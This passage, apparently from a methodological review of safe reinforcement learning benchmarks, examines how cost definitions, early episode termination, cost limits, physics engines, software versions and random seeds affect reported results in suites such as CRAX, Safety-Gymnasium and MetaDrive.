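In practice, Lagrangian methods tend to combine the two. CRAX updates the multiplier using the per-step limit $d/T$, so the strength of the penalty depends on roughly the quantity reported in the results. A second network, the cost critic, estimates discounted future cost, which determines which actions the penalty discourages. At γ = 0.99, a cost incurred 300 steps after the action that caused it counts for only about 5 per cent of its full value. If most of the cost comes from these delayed effects, the multiplier can keep rising and make the agent more cautious in general while doing little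 to correct the action responsible.

A method of this kind does not exactly solve either the discounted or the undiscounted problem. If it exceeds the reported limit, the cause may be a poor method or a mismatch between the discounted and undiscounted totals. Proofs have a similar gap, since CPO's bound on violations applies to discounted cost and does not directly cover an undiscounted score.

Sauté shows how much the discount can matter. In CRAX, it tracks a cost budget with its own discount. Tomilin and colleagues tried three values of this discount on Point Goal, with three seeds each and a stated cost limit of 25. The final undiscounted cost was 99.8 with a discount of 0.95, 93.6 with 0.99 and 0.2 with 0.999. The agent was safe at 0.999, but its return was slightly below zero.

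Tomilin and colleagues' formula requires the constraint to hold from every starting state, but they test it with an average over 128 episodes. A policy could pass that test and still exceed 25 from the more difficult starting layouts.

### Episodes that end early

An episode that ends early gives the agent fewer steps in which to incur cost. Suppose a walking robot breaks the speed limit on 10 per cent of its steps. Over 1,000 steps, its cost is 100. If it falls after 200 steps and the episode ends, its cost is 20, which is within a limit of 25 even though the robot broke the speed limit at the same rate.

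In CRAX, an episode ends early if the body of the ant, humanoid, six-legged robot, walker or hopper leaves a set range of heights or angles. Episodes with the arm or the half-cheetah always run for the full length. Of the eight kinds of task, only Pathway adds a cost for falling.

An agent normally avoids falling because a fall ends the episode, and the agent loses the reward from the remaining steps. But under a Lagrangian method, each remaining step is worth its reward minus the multiplier times its cost. If the multiplier is high enough to make this value negative on average, the agent does better by ending the episode.

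Some of Tomilin and colleagues' results seem to reflect shorter episodes. In Velocity, the humanoid's speed limit is strictest at level 3, so PPO, which ignores cost, should break it at least as often there as at level 2. Instead, from level 2 to level 3, its cost fell from 1,245 to 607 and its return from 5,966 to 2,583. Episodes about half as long would explain both changes, but the paper does not report episode lengths.

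Early endings may also explain why some constrained agents finish well under the limit. If training compares the average cost per step with $d/T$, where $T$ is the full episode length, a robot that always falls halfway through has to keep its episodic cost to 12.5. PPO-Lagrangian finished at 12.0 on the first level of Humanoid Velocity and at 9.6 on Spider Lift, where the robots can fall, but at 24.9 on Point Goal. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, since the tasks differ in many other ways.

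*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a library of safe reinforcement learning methods that includes versions of PPO and TRPO which stop an episode when its cost reaches the permitted amount. The paper reports a cost of exactly 25.00 for some of these runs and attributes it to the stopping rule in a footnote. If no episode can go past 25, an average of exactly 25.00 means that every test episode reached the limit and stopped there. The same policy might have had a much higher cost if the episodes had continued.

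Ending the episode early penalises the agent, which loses all later reward and so has a reason to delay incurring cost. On the ant's Velocity task, early-terminated PPO had a return of about 2,800, compared with about 3,260 for PPO-Lagrangian. Its cost figure would be meaningful for a real machine with an emergency stop that worked the same way, but it is a poor basis for comparison with methods that had to control their cost for all 1,000 steps.

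### Converting one cost into another

To convert costs between suites, a reader needs to know what triggers a cost in each suite, the per-step formula and its weights, and how the suite combines simultaneous violations. The reader also needs to know how many steps episodes actually lasted on average, how long each step is, and whether the total cost is discounted.

If two tasks differ only in episode length, dividing each cost by the average number of steps gives comparable rates. A cost of 25 over 1,000 steps and one of 50 over 2,000 steps are both 0.025 per step. The comparison is only approximate for a robot that starts from rest, because the slow first steps make up a larger share of a short episode. A difference in a single constant cost weight is also easy to remove.

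With other differences, the reported cost gives only a range for the number of unsafe steps. If all weights are 1 and at most three violations can happen at once, a summed cost of 24 means the agent was unsafe on 8 to 24 steps. A depth cost of 25 in hazards that do not overlap means at least 25 unsafe steps, and possibly hundreds if the robot stayed near the edges. An exact count would require the robot's position at every step. For a discounted total, the reader would need to know when each cost occurred.

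Costs with different triggers, such as 25 steps over a speed limit and 25 steps inside a hazard, have no common unit unless somebody decides how bad each one is. Ji and colleagues divide every cost by the cost limit, so a value above 1 is a violation on any task. This shows how close each policy came to its limit, but 0.8 on a speed task and 0.8 on a navigation task don't necessarily represent similar danger.

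Matching the definitions before training is safer. Tomilin and colleagues did this when they checked CRAX against Safety-Gymnasium on the ant's Velocity task. The triggers already matched there, and the team used the same limit, shortened CRAX's episodes from 2,000 steps to 1,000 and turned off its reward scaling.

Recomputing costs afterwards is less reliable, even with complete records, because the agent learned under the original definition. An agent trained with depth costs may have learned to cut across the edges of hazards, where cost is low. An indicator cost would count each of those steps in full, but the agent might have avoided them if it had been trained with that cost.

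## How does the choice of cost limit change the test?

Two papers that define cost the same way and run episodes of the same length can still set different tests if they train their agents to different cost limits. A tight limit mostly tests whether a method can keep cost down while still making progress on the task, whereas a loose limit may test little beyond how well the method earns reward.

### Where the limit of 25 came from

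Ray and colleagues chose the most common limit, 25, for their own experiments in 2019. It is not part of Safety Gym, but later groups adopted it as a default, even for tasks outside Safety Gym. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, use it throughout CRAX.

The limit varies much more in other recent papers. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) uses 25 by default and repeats some tests at 15 and 5. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) sets the limit to 0 for every existing method it tests. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) sets a different limit for each task based on its difficulty, and calls this standard practice. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) tests two limits per task and recommends a list of further limits.

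All four papers use Safety-Gymnasium, but they have few limits in common:

| Source | Goal, Point | Button, Point | Push, Point | Velocity tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoor and colleagues, tested | 10, 25 | 10, 25 | 10, 25 | 25, 400 |
| Spoor and colleagues, recommended | 15, 40 | 50, 150 | 10, 50 | 5, 400; also 200 for the hopper |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Liu and colleagues | 25, 15, 5 | 25 | not used | 25; for some robots also 15 and 5 |
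| Wagner and colleagues (harder level of Goal and Push) | 0 | not in main results | 0 | 0 |

### How to read a trade-off curve

A cost limit of 10 or 400 means little unless we know how much return an agent can earn at each cost. Spoor and colleagues measured this on eight tasks: Circle, Goal, Button and Push with the Point robot at the first level, and Velocity tasks with the hopper, walker, half-cheetah and ant.

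They removed the cost limit and trained PPO with a fixed penalty multiplier, using 25 values between 0.1 and 10. For each value, they ran ten seeds for 35 million steps each and averaged return and cost over the last 5 per cent of training. They then plotted each multiplier as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical, and the points formed a curve.

The horizontal axis shows the cost limit, and the height of the curve is roughly the best return that PPO found at that cost. The slope is the return an agent loses when the limit falls by one unit. Spoor and colleagues call the limit restrictive where the curve is steep. Where it is flat, tightening the limit reduces the agent's return only slightly.

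An agent that maximises return minus a multiplier λ times cost benefits from one more unit of cost only if that unit adds more than λ to return. If the curve of return against cost is smooth and flattens to the right, the agent therefore settles where the slope equals λ. This does not hold exactly in these experiments, because the researchers rescaled the updates so that reward and cost have equal influence at a multiplier of 1. Even after this rescaling, the best fixed multiplier for a limit of 25 ranged from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button.

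The shape of the curve differs by task. On Circle, return climbs steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then hardly rises. On Button, the slope is nearly constant. The hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

The hopper's last steep stretch probably reflects PPO more than the task. Someone with two trained policies, one low-cost and one high-cost, could pick between them at random at the start of each episode. The average cost and return would then lie on the straight line between the two policies' points. A curve of the best possible returns can therefore never fall below such a line, but a curve that flattens and then steepens does. Either PPO missed better policies at intermediate costs, or the researchers' smoothing distorted the curve.

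Slopes are also hard to compare between tasks. Spoor and colleagues found steeper curves on the Velocity tasks than on the navigation tasks, and concluded that the Velocity constraints are more restrictive. But they attribute the difference to the scales of return and cost. Doubling every reward would double the slope without making the constraint harder to satisfy.

### Why methods change places

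Suppose the best possible return on a task rises by 2 for each unit of cost, reaches 40 at a cost of 20, and then stays there. Method A gets the best possible return for the cost it incurs, but always finishes 5 units under its limit. Method B meets its limit exactly, but its return is 4 below the best possible. At a limit of 20, A has a return of 30 and B has 36. At a limit of 40, A has 40 and B still has 36. Finishing under the limit lowers the return where the curve is steep, so precise control of cost matters most there. It doesn't affect the return where the curve is flat, so the method that learns the better policy for its cost ranks higher.

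Spoor and colleagues compared three methods at two limits on each task: PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with the PID-controlled multiplier, and PPO with the fixed multiplier that their curves suggested for that limit. Some of the results for the first two were:

| Task | Limit | PPO-Lagrangian: return (cost) | PID multiplier: return (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Circle | 25 | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
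| Goal | 10 | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Goal | 25 | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Button | 10 | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) |
| Button | 25 | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| Hopper Velocity | 25 | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Hopper Velocity | 400 | 1,683 (357.8) | 1,713 (347.5) |

The effect of changing the cost limit varied widely between tasks. Lowering it from 25 to 10 cut PPO-Lagrangian's return by 71 per cent on Goal but did not reduce it on Circle. For the hopper, making the limit 16 times higher raised the cost from about 25 to 358 without increasing the return.

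If the winner is the method with the highest average return within the cost limit, the winner changed between the two limits on six of the eight tasks. PPO-Lagrangian won at both limits on the walker's task. Goal had no winner at the limit of 25 because all three methods exceeded it, two of them by about half a unit.

Some of these changes are weak evidence. At a limit of 10 on Circle, PPO-Lagrangian led the PID version by 1.1, but the standard deviation of returns across seeds was about 5. At a limit of 25 on Button, the PID version won only because PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit with a cost of 26.7, so a scoring rule with a tolerance of two units would have reversed the result.

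Comparing returns across cost limits can reveal some of the noise. Loosening a limit cannot lower the best possible return, because every policy that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one, so any drop in return must come from training rather than the task. For example, PPO-Lagrangian's return with the ant fell from 3,387 at a limit of 25 to 2,727 at a limit of 400.

The PID version's failure on Goal is too large to be noise, but it may reflect the settings more than the method. When the limit dropped from 25 to 10, its cost only fell from 30.8 to 27.5. Spoor and colleagues tried a single setting of the controller. With that setting, a cost 20 units over the limit adds only 0.002 to the accumulated part of the multiplier at each update. The multiplier started at 1, and the best fixed value for a limit of 10 was 4.67, so the controller may have raised it too slowly to reach that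 value.

Liu and colleagues' results show similar changes among off-policy methods, which learn from stored experience, whereas PPO uses only fresh experience. On the Point robot's Goal task, a method called CVPO had the highest return at all three limits, between 25.8 and 26.8. Its cost was 24.9 at the default limit of 25, 17.8 at 15 and 7.3 at 5, so it ranked first at 25 but exceeded the two lower limits. TD3-PID, which combines the off-policy algorithm TD3 with a PID-controlled multiplier, ranked first at 15 and 5. Ranked the same way, SAC-SGPC, one of the two methods that Liu and colleagues propose, came second at 25, third at 15 and fourth at 5.

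They also report that their methods' advantage grows on several tasks as the limit tightens. On the walker's task, SAC-SGPC's cost was only 1.5 with a limit of 25, so lowering the limit to 5 required little change and reduced its return by only 8 per cent. Staying well below the limit is useful if the limit may later tighten, but it is different from getting the most return within a given limit.

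### One task, several curves

A trade-off curve depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. On Circle, Spoor and colleagues repeated their experiment with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, using 15 multipliers and five seeds. The curve had a different shape, and PPO achieved the better trade-off.

On Goal, the difference seems to go the other way. PPO-Lagrangian's return of 6.6 at a cost of 9.1 suggests that a limit of 10 leaves little room for good performance. But Liu and colleagues, who name the same Safety-Gymnasium task, report a return of 22.8 at a cost of 3.4 for TD3-PID. The two papers differ in algorithm, training length, implementation and evaluation. Even so, the task apparently allows high return at low cost, and the steep part of PPO's curve there is largely due to limits in how PPO was learning. A list of informative limits based only on PPO might be wrong for other algorithms.

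### Limits that are too loose or too tight

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on CRAX with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to each limit on all the tasks, but lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. A curve of return against cost limit that flattens as the limit rises would produce this result.

The cost limit of 25 was not binding at the easiest level of two CRAX tasks, where unconstrained PPO finished with an average cost of 20.2 on Humanoid Height and 15.0 on Walker Pathway. It was also not binding at the second level of Walker Pathway, where PPO's cost was 21.8. PPO had the highest return of any method that met the limit at that level and at the first level of Humanoid Height, so an algorithm with no safety mechanism counts as the winner in both cases.

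Methods can still earn different returns on such tasks, but the differences don't measure how well they handle a constraint. At the first level of Walker Pathway, every method was well within the limit, yet returns ranged from 877 for FOCOPS to 9,137 for P3O. The gap reflects how well each method learned to walk, or how much its safety mechanism interfered when it wasn't needed.

On Humanoid Height, Tomilin and colleagues report that no method exceeded the limit during training. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier starts at zero, so it should have stayed there, making the method equivalent to PPO. Yet its return was 2,793, compared with PPO's 5,230. Early falls may be the cause, since CRAX updates the multiplier using the cost per step rather than the episode's total.

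Whether a limit binds also depends on the algorithm. Unconstrained SAC exceeded the limit of 25 on Humanoid Height. PPO may have stayed under it only because it never found the behaviour with higher reward and higher cost.

Li and colleagues examined the opposite problem, a limit too tight for the task. They argue that a uniform limit makes simple tasks trivial and difficult ones impossible. They usually set the limit at 5 for Velocity tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. To test their argument, they trained four methods with a limit of 20 on every task. PPO-Lagrangian receives the true cost, while PbCRL (their own method), RLSF and PPO-BT must infer it from comparisons between episodes or parts of episodes.

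| Task and limit | PPO-Lagrangian: return (cost) | PbCRL: return (cost) | RLSF: return (cost) | PPO-BT: return (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, 35 | 4.77 (36.2) | 3.20 (34.9) | 1.07 (20.1) | 4.09 (41.9) |
| Push, 20 | 1.81 (19.8) | 1.77 (20.7) | 0.73 (14.4) | 1.90 (28.2) |
| Button, 40 | 8.96 (38.3) | 8.73 (37.5) | −2.01 (4.3) | 9.01 (50.8) |
| Button, 20 | 2.62 (18.5) | 1.78 (19.1) | −2.73 (3.4) | 1.97 (25.7) |

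Under the tight cost limit, the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, PbCRL and PPO-BT fell to near zero on Push and Button. They ended up within 0.13 of each other on Push and 0.84 on Button, which leaves little basis for ranking the methods by performance. Li and colleagues conclude that the methods' capabilities became indistinguishable, but their costs still differed. PPO-BT exceeded the limit by 41 per cent on Push and 29 per cent on Button, while PPO-Lagrangian met it on both.

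Their results do not support the claim about simple tasks. With a limit of 20 on the three Velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was between 19.5 and 20.8, so the limit was still constraining it. PPO-BT exceeded the limit on all three tasks.

### Testing at zero

Wagner and colleagues object to any positive cost limit in the most dangerous applications. If a unit of cost stands for a robot hitting a person, even one unit is unacceptable. In their view, a limit of 25 or 15 is then a setting that researchers tune rather than a requirement for the system. Cost is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the agent practically never incurs any. A zero limit therefore turns the usual constraint on average cost into a ban on all unsafe events.

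A cost limit of zero changes how some methods behave. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier can only rise, because cost can never fall below the limit. Accidents from early in training, when the agent is least skilled, therefore still count toward the penalty long after it has improved. The PID version can partly recover because one of its terms shrinks as cost falls, but its accumulated term never shrinks.

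CPO has a different problem. When it can't find a policy near the current one that meets the cost limit, it makes an update that only reduces cost. Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which the agent can enter a state with two actions, one safe and one potentially unsafe. The best policy is to enter and choose the safe action, which earns reward at no cost. But an untrained agent sometimes chooses the other action, so entering raises its expected cost. CPO's updates never make the agent more likely to enter than it was at the start.

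SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction possible in a step of that size, so the rest of the step can go towards reward. The share was 75 per cent in the main experiments. The paper that proposes SB-TRPO compares it with ten existing methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On the harder version of Point Goal, SB-TRPO had a return of 2.4 and an average cost of 18, and 68 per cent of its episodes had no cost. CPO was safer, with a cost of 9.3 and 86 per cent of episodes free of cost, but its return was −1.5. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 2.8 and a cost of 42, with 47 per cent of episodes free of cost. The cost limit was zero, and none of the three came near it. On the hopper's Velocity task, CPO did reach zero cost, with a return of 880, slightly above SB-TRPO's 860.

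A zero cost limit is the right test for someone who cannot accept any violations, and popular methods with their usual settings often fail it. The results are weaker evidence that SB-TRPO is the better algorithm. The researchers set the existing methods' limit to zero but otherwise kept the defaults from SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement learning methods. They warn that multiplier methods are highly sensitive to the multiplier's starting value at a zero limit, yet they tried only one value, 0.001, for PPO-Lagrangian, while they searched a range of values for the share of cost reduction in SB-TRPO.

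They also ran the existing methods with a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the agents became much less safe and their return rose little, while on the harder ones return rose modestly. But two of the paper's main measures are the share of episodes without any cost and a return that counts any episode with a cost as zero, so an agent that correctly uses a budget of 15 scores badly on both.

Testing an agent for a finite number of episodes cannot confirm that it meets a cost limit of zero. An agent that completes 50 test episodes without any cost could still violate the constraint in up to about 6 per cent of episodes, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

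### One limit, several limits or a curve

The main advantage of a shared limit is that researchers cannot choose the limit that makes their own method look best. It also allows comparisons across papers when the tasks and cost definitions match. But how strict a given limit is depends on the task. A limit of 25 was irrelevant on Walker Pathway, while a limit of 20 left almost no room for reward on Push.

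Task-specific limits avoid this problem, but they help comparison only if different groups choose the same ones. Li and colleagues looked for informative limits, as did Spoor and colleagues. Both used 5 as one of the limits for the half-cheetah and walker, but for Button, Li's group chose 40 and Spoor's chose 50 and 150. Li's group chose its limits in a paper that introduces a new method, so the limits could favor that method even if nobody intended it. Spoor and colleagues suggest that the creators of new tasks publish recommended limits with them, which would take the choice away from people promoting a method.

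Their own list of cost limits needs more testing. It does not include 25 for any task, and they tested the automatic multipliers at only a few of the listed limits, 10 on Push and 400 on the Velocity tasks. A limit that is informative about algorithms can also be far from any sensible idea of safety, since 400 allows a robot to break the speed limit on 40 per cent of its steps.

Reporting a whole curve avoids having to pick one limit. If one method's curve is higher at every cost, that method is better whatever the limit, and if two curves cross, a reader can see where. But producing a curve takes a lot of computing. Spoor and colleagues used 250 training runs per task, at about 23 processor-core hours per run. Tomilin and colleagues report that a PPO run on the arm's Reach task in CRAX takes 13 minutes, so 250 runs would take a little over two days on one graphics processor. Testing three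 or four well-spaced limits would take less computing and would often be enough to reveal a change in how the methods rank.

Curves can also include methods that do not take a cost limit. SB-TRPO cannot be set to a limit of 25, but Wagner and colleagues varied its share of cost reduction and plotted return against the probability of a safe episode, which gave a nearly straight line. The existing methods mostly fell below that line. A fuller comparison would plot a line for each of them as well, rather than a single point.

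A curve of return against achieved cost can hide a failure to meet the limit. On Goal, the PID version had a cost limit of 10 but reached a cost of 27.5, with a return of 22.3. Spoor and colleagues note that results like this still lie close to the best trade-off they found, so the method looks fine on the graph. The failure is visible only if each point is labelled with its cost limit.

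## Do the physics engine and software version change results?

A different physics engine or software version can change how fast an agent learns and how much cost it incurs. The size of the effect is hard to measure because groups that switch engines usually switch training code too. Even two runs of the same code with the same seed can produce quite different costs.

### What the engine computes

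A physics engine moves a simulation forward in small time steps. At each step it first looks for bodies that touch or overlap. It then calculates contact forces that stop bodies from passing through each other and resist sliding, and finally it updates every speed and position. In simplified form, the update is

$$M\,\frac{v_{t+1}-v_t}{h}=\tau+g+J^{\top}f,\qquad q_{t+1}=q_t+h\,v_{t+1}.$$

Here $q$ contains the positions and joint angles, $v$ their velocities, $M$ the masses and $h$ the length of the time step. The forces are $\tau$ from the motors, $g$ from gravity and the robot's own motion, and $f$ from contacts. The matrix $J^{\top}$ converts $f$ into forces on each joint.

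Two engines that simulate the same robot should compute nearly the same values for most of these terms, but contact forces are harder to model. The force on a foot jumps from zero just above the floor to a large value once the foot lands, and engines approximate this jump in different ways. MuJoCo, for example, lets bodies sink into each other slightly and then pushes them apart.

These differences matter most when the cost depends on contact. In CRAX's Lift task, a restricted foot might stay on the floor for ten steps in one engine but bounce in another and touch the floor on only six, so the same footfall would have a cost of 10 in the first engine and 6 in the second. The engine can also affect the cost from Safety-Gymnasium's vases, because the robot can incur a cost by moving a vase, and friction affects how easily it moves. Flat hazard zones depend less on the engine, since the suite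 only has to check the robot's position.

The time step also affects the measured cost. At a cost of 1 per step, a contact lasting 0.2 seconds would add 25 to the total for CRAX's Point robot but only 4 for its ant, whose time steps last 0.05 seconds. If a suite checks for contact only when the agent acts, it can also miss a brief touch during a long step. An ant moving at 2.62 metres per second covers 13 centimetres in one step.

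Software also differs in how it turns the policy's output into a motor command. Motors usually accept values between −1 and 1, but many policies draw actions from a normal distribution, which has no limits. Some programs clip values outside the range, while others use the tanh function to squash every value smoothly into it. If the raw values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a motor runs at full power on 32 per cent of steps with clipping, but exceeds 99 per cent of full power on fewer than 1 per cent with squashing. An untrained robot would therefore move more violently with clipping, which could change how often it hits things.

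### One task on two engines

Tomilin and colleagues checked CRAX against Safety-Gymnasium on the ant's Velocity task by training one set of agents on MJX and another on ordinary MuJoCo. Both sets used PPO-Lagrangian with ten seeds, 2 million training steps and a cost limit of 25.

The CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium agents both reached a return of close to 3,000, with costs that oscillated around the limit. CRAX's agents levelled off after about 1.0 million steps, compared with about 1.9 million for Safety-Gymnasium's, and overshot the limit less.

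The similar final returns are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because any agent that learns to walk near the speed limit will end up with a similar return. At each step, the standard ant earns roughly its forward speed in metres per second plus 1 for staying upright, minus a penalty for effort. An ant that walks at the limit of 2.62 metres per second for 1,000 steps earns about 3,600 before the penalty in either engine. The limit does not determine how quickly the agent learns, and there the results differed almost twofold, so a comparison that stopped at 1 million steps would have favoured CRAX.

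The faster learning may not be due to the engine. MJX and MuJoCo handle contacts differently, but the training code also differed. The Safety-Gymnasium agents were trained with the OmniSafe library, and the CRAX agents with Tomilin and colleagues' own code. The two versions of PPO have different network sizes and optimiser settings. With OmniSafe, MuJoCo clips the actions, whereas CRAX squashes them.

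The treatment of actions explains one difference. At the start of training, the return was about −175 in Safety-Gymnasium and −10 in CRAX, but the gap closed as training went on. The effort penalty grows with the square of each action, and Safety-Gymnasium applies it before clipping. A raw action of 2 therefore counts as 4 in the penalty, even though the motor receives only 1, whereas a squashed action never counts as more than 1. The smaller overshoot in CRAX could likewise come from how each program updates the multiplier.

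Velocity was also a favourable task for the comparison because its cost depends on speed, so contacts affect that cost only through the way the ant walks. A task with solid obstacles would test the engines' differences more directly. Tomilin and colleagues note that MJX lacks some of MuJoCo's collision types, which limits the scenarios that CRAX can include.

To isolate the engine's effect, researchers would have to run the same training code on both engines, with the same networks and treatment of actions. They would also need to test several methods to see whether their ranking changes. A check that takes less compute would be to take policies trained in one engine and run them in the other without further training. Any change in cost would then come from the simulation.

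### How much the training code can matter

Ji and colleagues compared their SafePO library with older implementations of the same methods on ten tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The table shows some of their results for SafePO, OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents and RL-Safety-Algorithms, a library by Sven Gronauer. Returns are fractions of unconstrained PPO's return, and the costs in brackets are multiples of the limit.

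| Task and method | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, CPO | 0.78 (1.10) | 0.81 (1.99) | 0.28 (2.05) |
| Point Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 (0.91) | 0.65 (0.94) | 0.33 (0.72) |
| Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47 (1.50) | 0.66 (0.77) | no result |
| Humanoid Velocity, CPO | 0.71 (0.01) | 0.05 (0.19) | 0.36 (0.83) |
| Humanoid Velocity, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 (2.38) | 0.05 (0.01) | 0.71 (0.79) |

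On Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 50 per cent above the limit in SafePO but 23 per cent below it in OpenAI's library. TRPO-Lagrangian was clearly better than PPO-Lagrangian in SafePO, while the two were almost equal in OpenAI's library. On Humanoid Velocity, TRPO-Lagrangian earned nearly the same return in SafePO and Gronauer's library, but its cost was three times as high in SafePO.

Ji and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that SafePO is correct, and they had an interest in it doing well. Some of the differences probably come from the small number of seeds or from different settings. Even so, implementations of the same method clearly can perform differently. This also happened on the ant's Velocity task, where PPO-Lagrangian finished with a cost of 5.4 in SafePO's tests while OmniSafe's version stayed around 25 in the comparison with CRAX, even though both ran on MuJoCo.

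### Changes between versions

Old Safety Gym results are hard to reproduce. The suite requires version 2.0.2.7 of mujoco-py, which dates from October 2019. Ji and colleagues also report that the version of NumPy it uses causes errors. A group comparing a new method with old results must either recreate the old software or move to Safety-Gymnasium.

Safety-Gymnasium uses a different version of MuJoCo from Safety Gym, and its Point and Car robots are steadier. A robot that shakes less may cross the edge of a hazard less often, so its cost could fall without any improvement in the method. Ji and colleagues also found that one of Safety Gym's simulated distance sensors, the "natural lidar", could not detect low objects. An agent that relied on this sensor had less information about its surroundings than it would have had with a working one.

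Later releases of a benchmark can also change its environments. In Safety-Gymnasium's README, Ji and colleagues announce that versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.0 update the environments for tasks with camera images and tasks that run on Isaac Gym, such as the robotic hands. The notice does not describe the changes, so a reader would need the project's changelog or code to find out whether they affect scores. It does not mention the standard navigation and Velocity tasks.

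The two versions were too large for PyPI, where most people get Python software, so the notice included instructions to download them from GitHub. Two groups could both use "Safety-Gymnasium" but have different versions of the camera tasks. The task names may not distinguish the versions, as "SafetyFormulaOne1-v0" is still the README's example of a camera task. Stating the release number or the exact version of the code in a paper would show which one was used.

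A normal installation of Safety-Gymnasium should give every user the same physics, because its installation file requires exactly version 2.3.0 of the MuJoCo physics engine and version 0.26.3 of Gymnasium, the library that connects agents to tasks.

### The same code, run twice

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested whether scores from an image-recognition model could make PPO-Lagrangian safer, mostly on driving tasks. They also repeated some of their training runs, which shows how much results can vary without any deliberate change.

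One of their tasks was FormulaOne, from Safety-Gymnasium, in which a racing car follows a walled track. They repeated five training runs on a version with 200 barriers. Return differed by up to 47 per cent between a run and its repeat. In four of the five pairs, one run's cost was more than double the other's in at least one training epoch (20,000 steps). A full run has 50 epochs, so these large gaps in cost could have been brief.

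In a second comparison, Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of agents on a harder version of the track, using the same settings and the same five seeds for both. The table shows each agent's average cost over the last ten epochs, a longer period than in the first comparison. The cost limit was 25.

| Seed | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16.1 | 21.6 |
| 123 | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| 456 | 32.6 | 12.1 |
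| 789 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| 1024 | 17.4 | 12.7 |
| Mean | 22.5 | 17.9 |

Seed 456 had the highest cost in the first set and the lowest in the second. One agent broke the limit in the first set, and none did in the second.

A seed fixes the random numbers a program draws, but graphics processors can still add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the last digits of the result. In a simulation with collisions, a tiny difference can decide whether a car clips a barrier, and the agent then learns from different experience. This explanation is plausible here because Tetteh and Fleming used a shared cluster with several models of graphics processor, but they did not test it.

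Researchers sometimes pair two methods by seed and count how often the new one does better. Pairing helps only if runs with the same seed share some of their random variation. If rerunning the same method with the same seed changes the result as much as it did for seed 456, pairing removes little of the noise.

Repeat runs also differed by almost as much as the study's main effect. Tetteh and Fleming call an episode catastrophic if its cost exceeds 100. On the hardest of three MetaDrive settings, their method reduced the share of catastrophic episodes from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent, a drop of 12.2 percentage points. When they trained their method again with the same settings, the share on the four seeds common to both sets differed by 11.5 points. The main comparison used ten seeds per method, and the 95 per cent interval for the drop was 3.2 to 21.8 points. Tetteh and Fleming reasonably treat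 the direction of the effect as detectable but its size as imprecise.

### Tests that cannot be repeated

Randomness in the test episodes can change a score even when the policy stays the same. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated three trained FormulaOne policies twice and measured an average cost of 36.0 the first time and 40.9 the second.

MetaDrive could place different traffic on the same road each time an episode began, even with the same scenario number. It also carried information over between episodes run in the same simulator, so a result could depend on which episodes came before it. Tetteh and Fleming solved both problems by keeping each scenario's traffic the same and starting a new simulator for every episode. When they then repeated five episodes, the returns, costs and lengths were identical.

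Their conclusions changed along with the test procedure. On the middle MetaDrive setting, the share of catastrophic episodes fell from 41 to 26 per cent with their method under the earlier procedure, but rose slightly, from 26 to 28 per cent, under the final one. The two comparisons also used different trained policies and numbers of episodes, so the simulator may account for only part of the reversal.

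The evaluation code also replaced each scenario number with its remainder after division by 10,000, the size of the training pool. Scenario 10,000 became scenario 0, for example, so the roads that looked new came from the training pool. The results therefore do not measure how well the agents drive on unfamiliar roads.

Tetteh and Fleming found no working way to set the starting state in Bullet-Safety-Gym. The same seed gave different starting positions, so they could not test two policies on identical episodes and instead ran 200 episodes per policy. About 13 per cent of episodes in their results were catastrophic. The standard error of that rate is about 2.4 percentage points with 200 episodes and 7.5 with 20, so a 20-episode test could easily show a gap of several points between two equally safe policies.

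## How much of a reported gain comes from seeds and tuning?

Seeds and tuning can account for much, and sometimes all, of a reported gain. In CRAX, changing one general setting of PPO-Lagrangian raised its return on a task from 25 to 81 and moved it past FOCOPS, which had been well ahead. Chance also matters a lot when researchers train only a few agents. With three agents per method, the margin of error in CRAX averaged about 40 per cent of the score.

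### Seeds and confidence intervals

A random seed determines the starting weights of the agent's neural network, the actions it tries and the layouts it meets. Luck can have lasting effects, because an agent that happens to reach a goal early in training has more useful experience to learn from. Researchers therefore train several agents that differ only in their seeds and average the final scores.

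The standard deviation shows how much the agents' scores differ from each other. A confidence interval shows how far their average may be from the average that unlimited seeds would give. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) computes a 95 per cent interval with the usual formula,

$$\bar{x}\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average score, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of seeds. If five agents have an average return of 30 and a standard deviation of 5, the interval runs from 25.6 to 34.4. Training 20 agents would halve its width but leave the standard deviation at about 5. Papers draw both quantities as shaded bands around a curve, so a reader has to check which one a graph shows.

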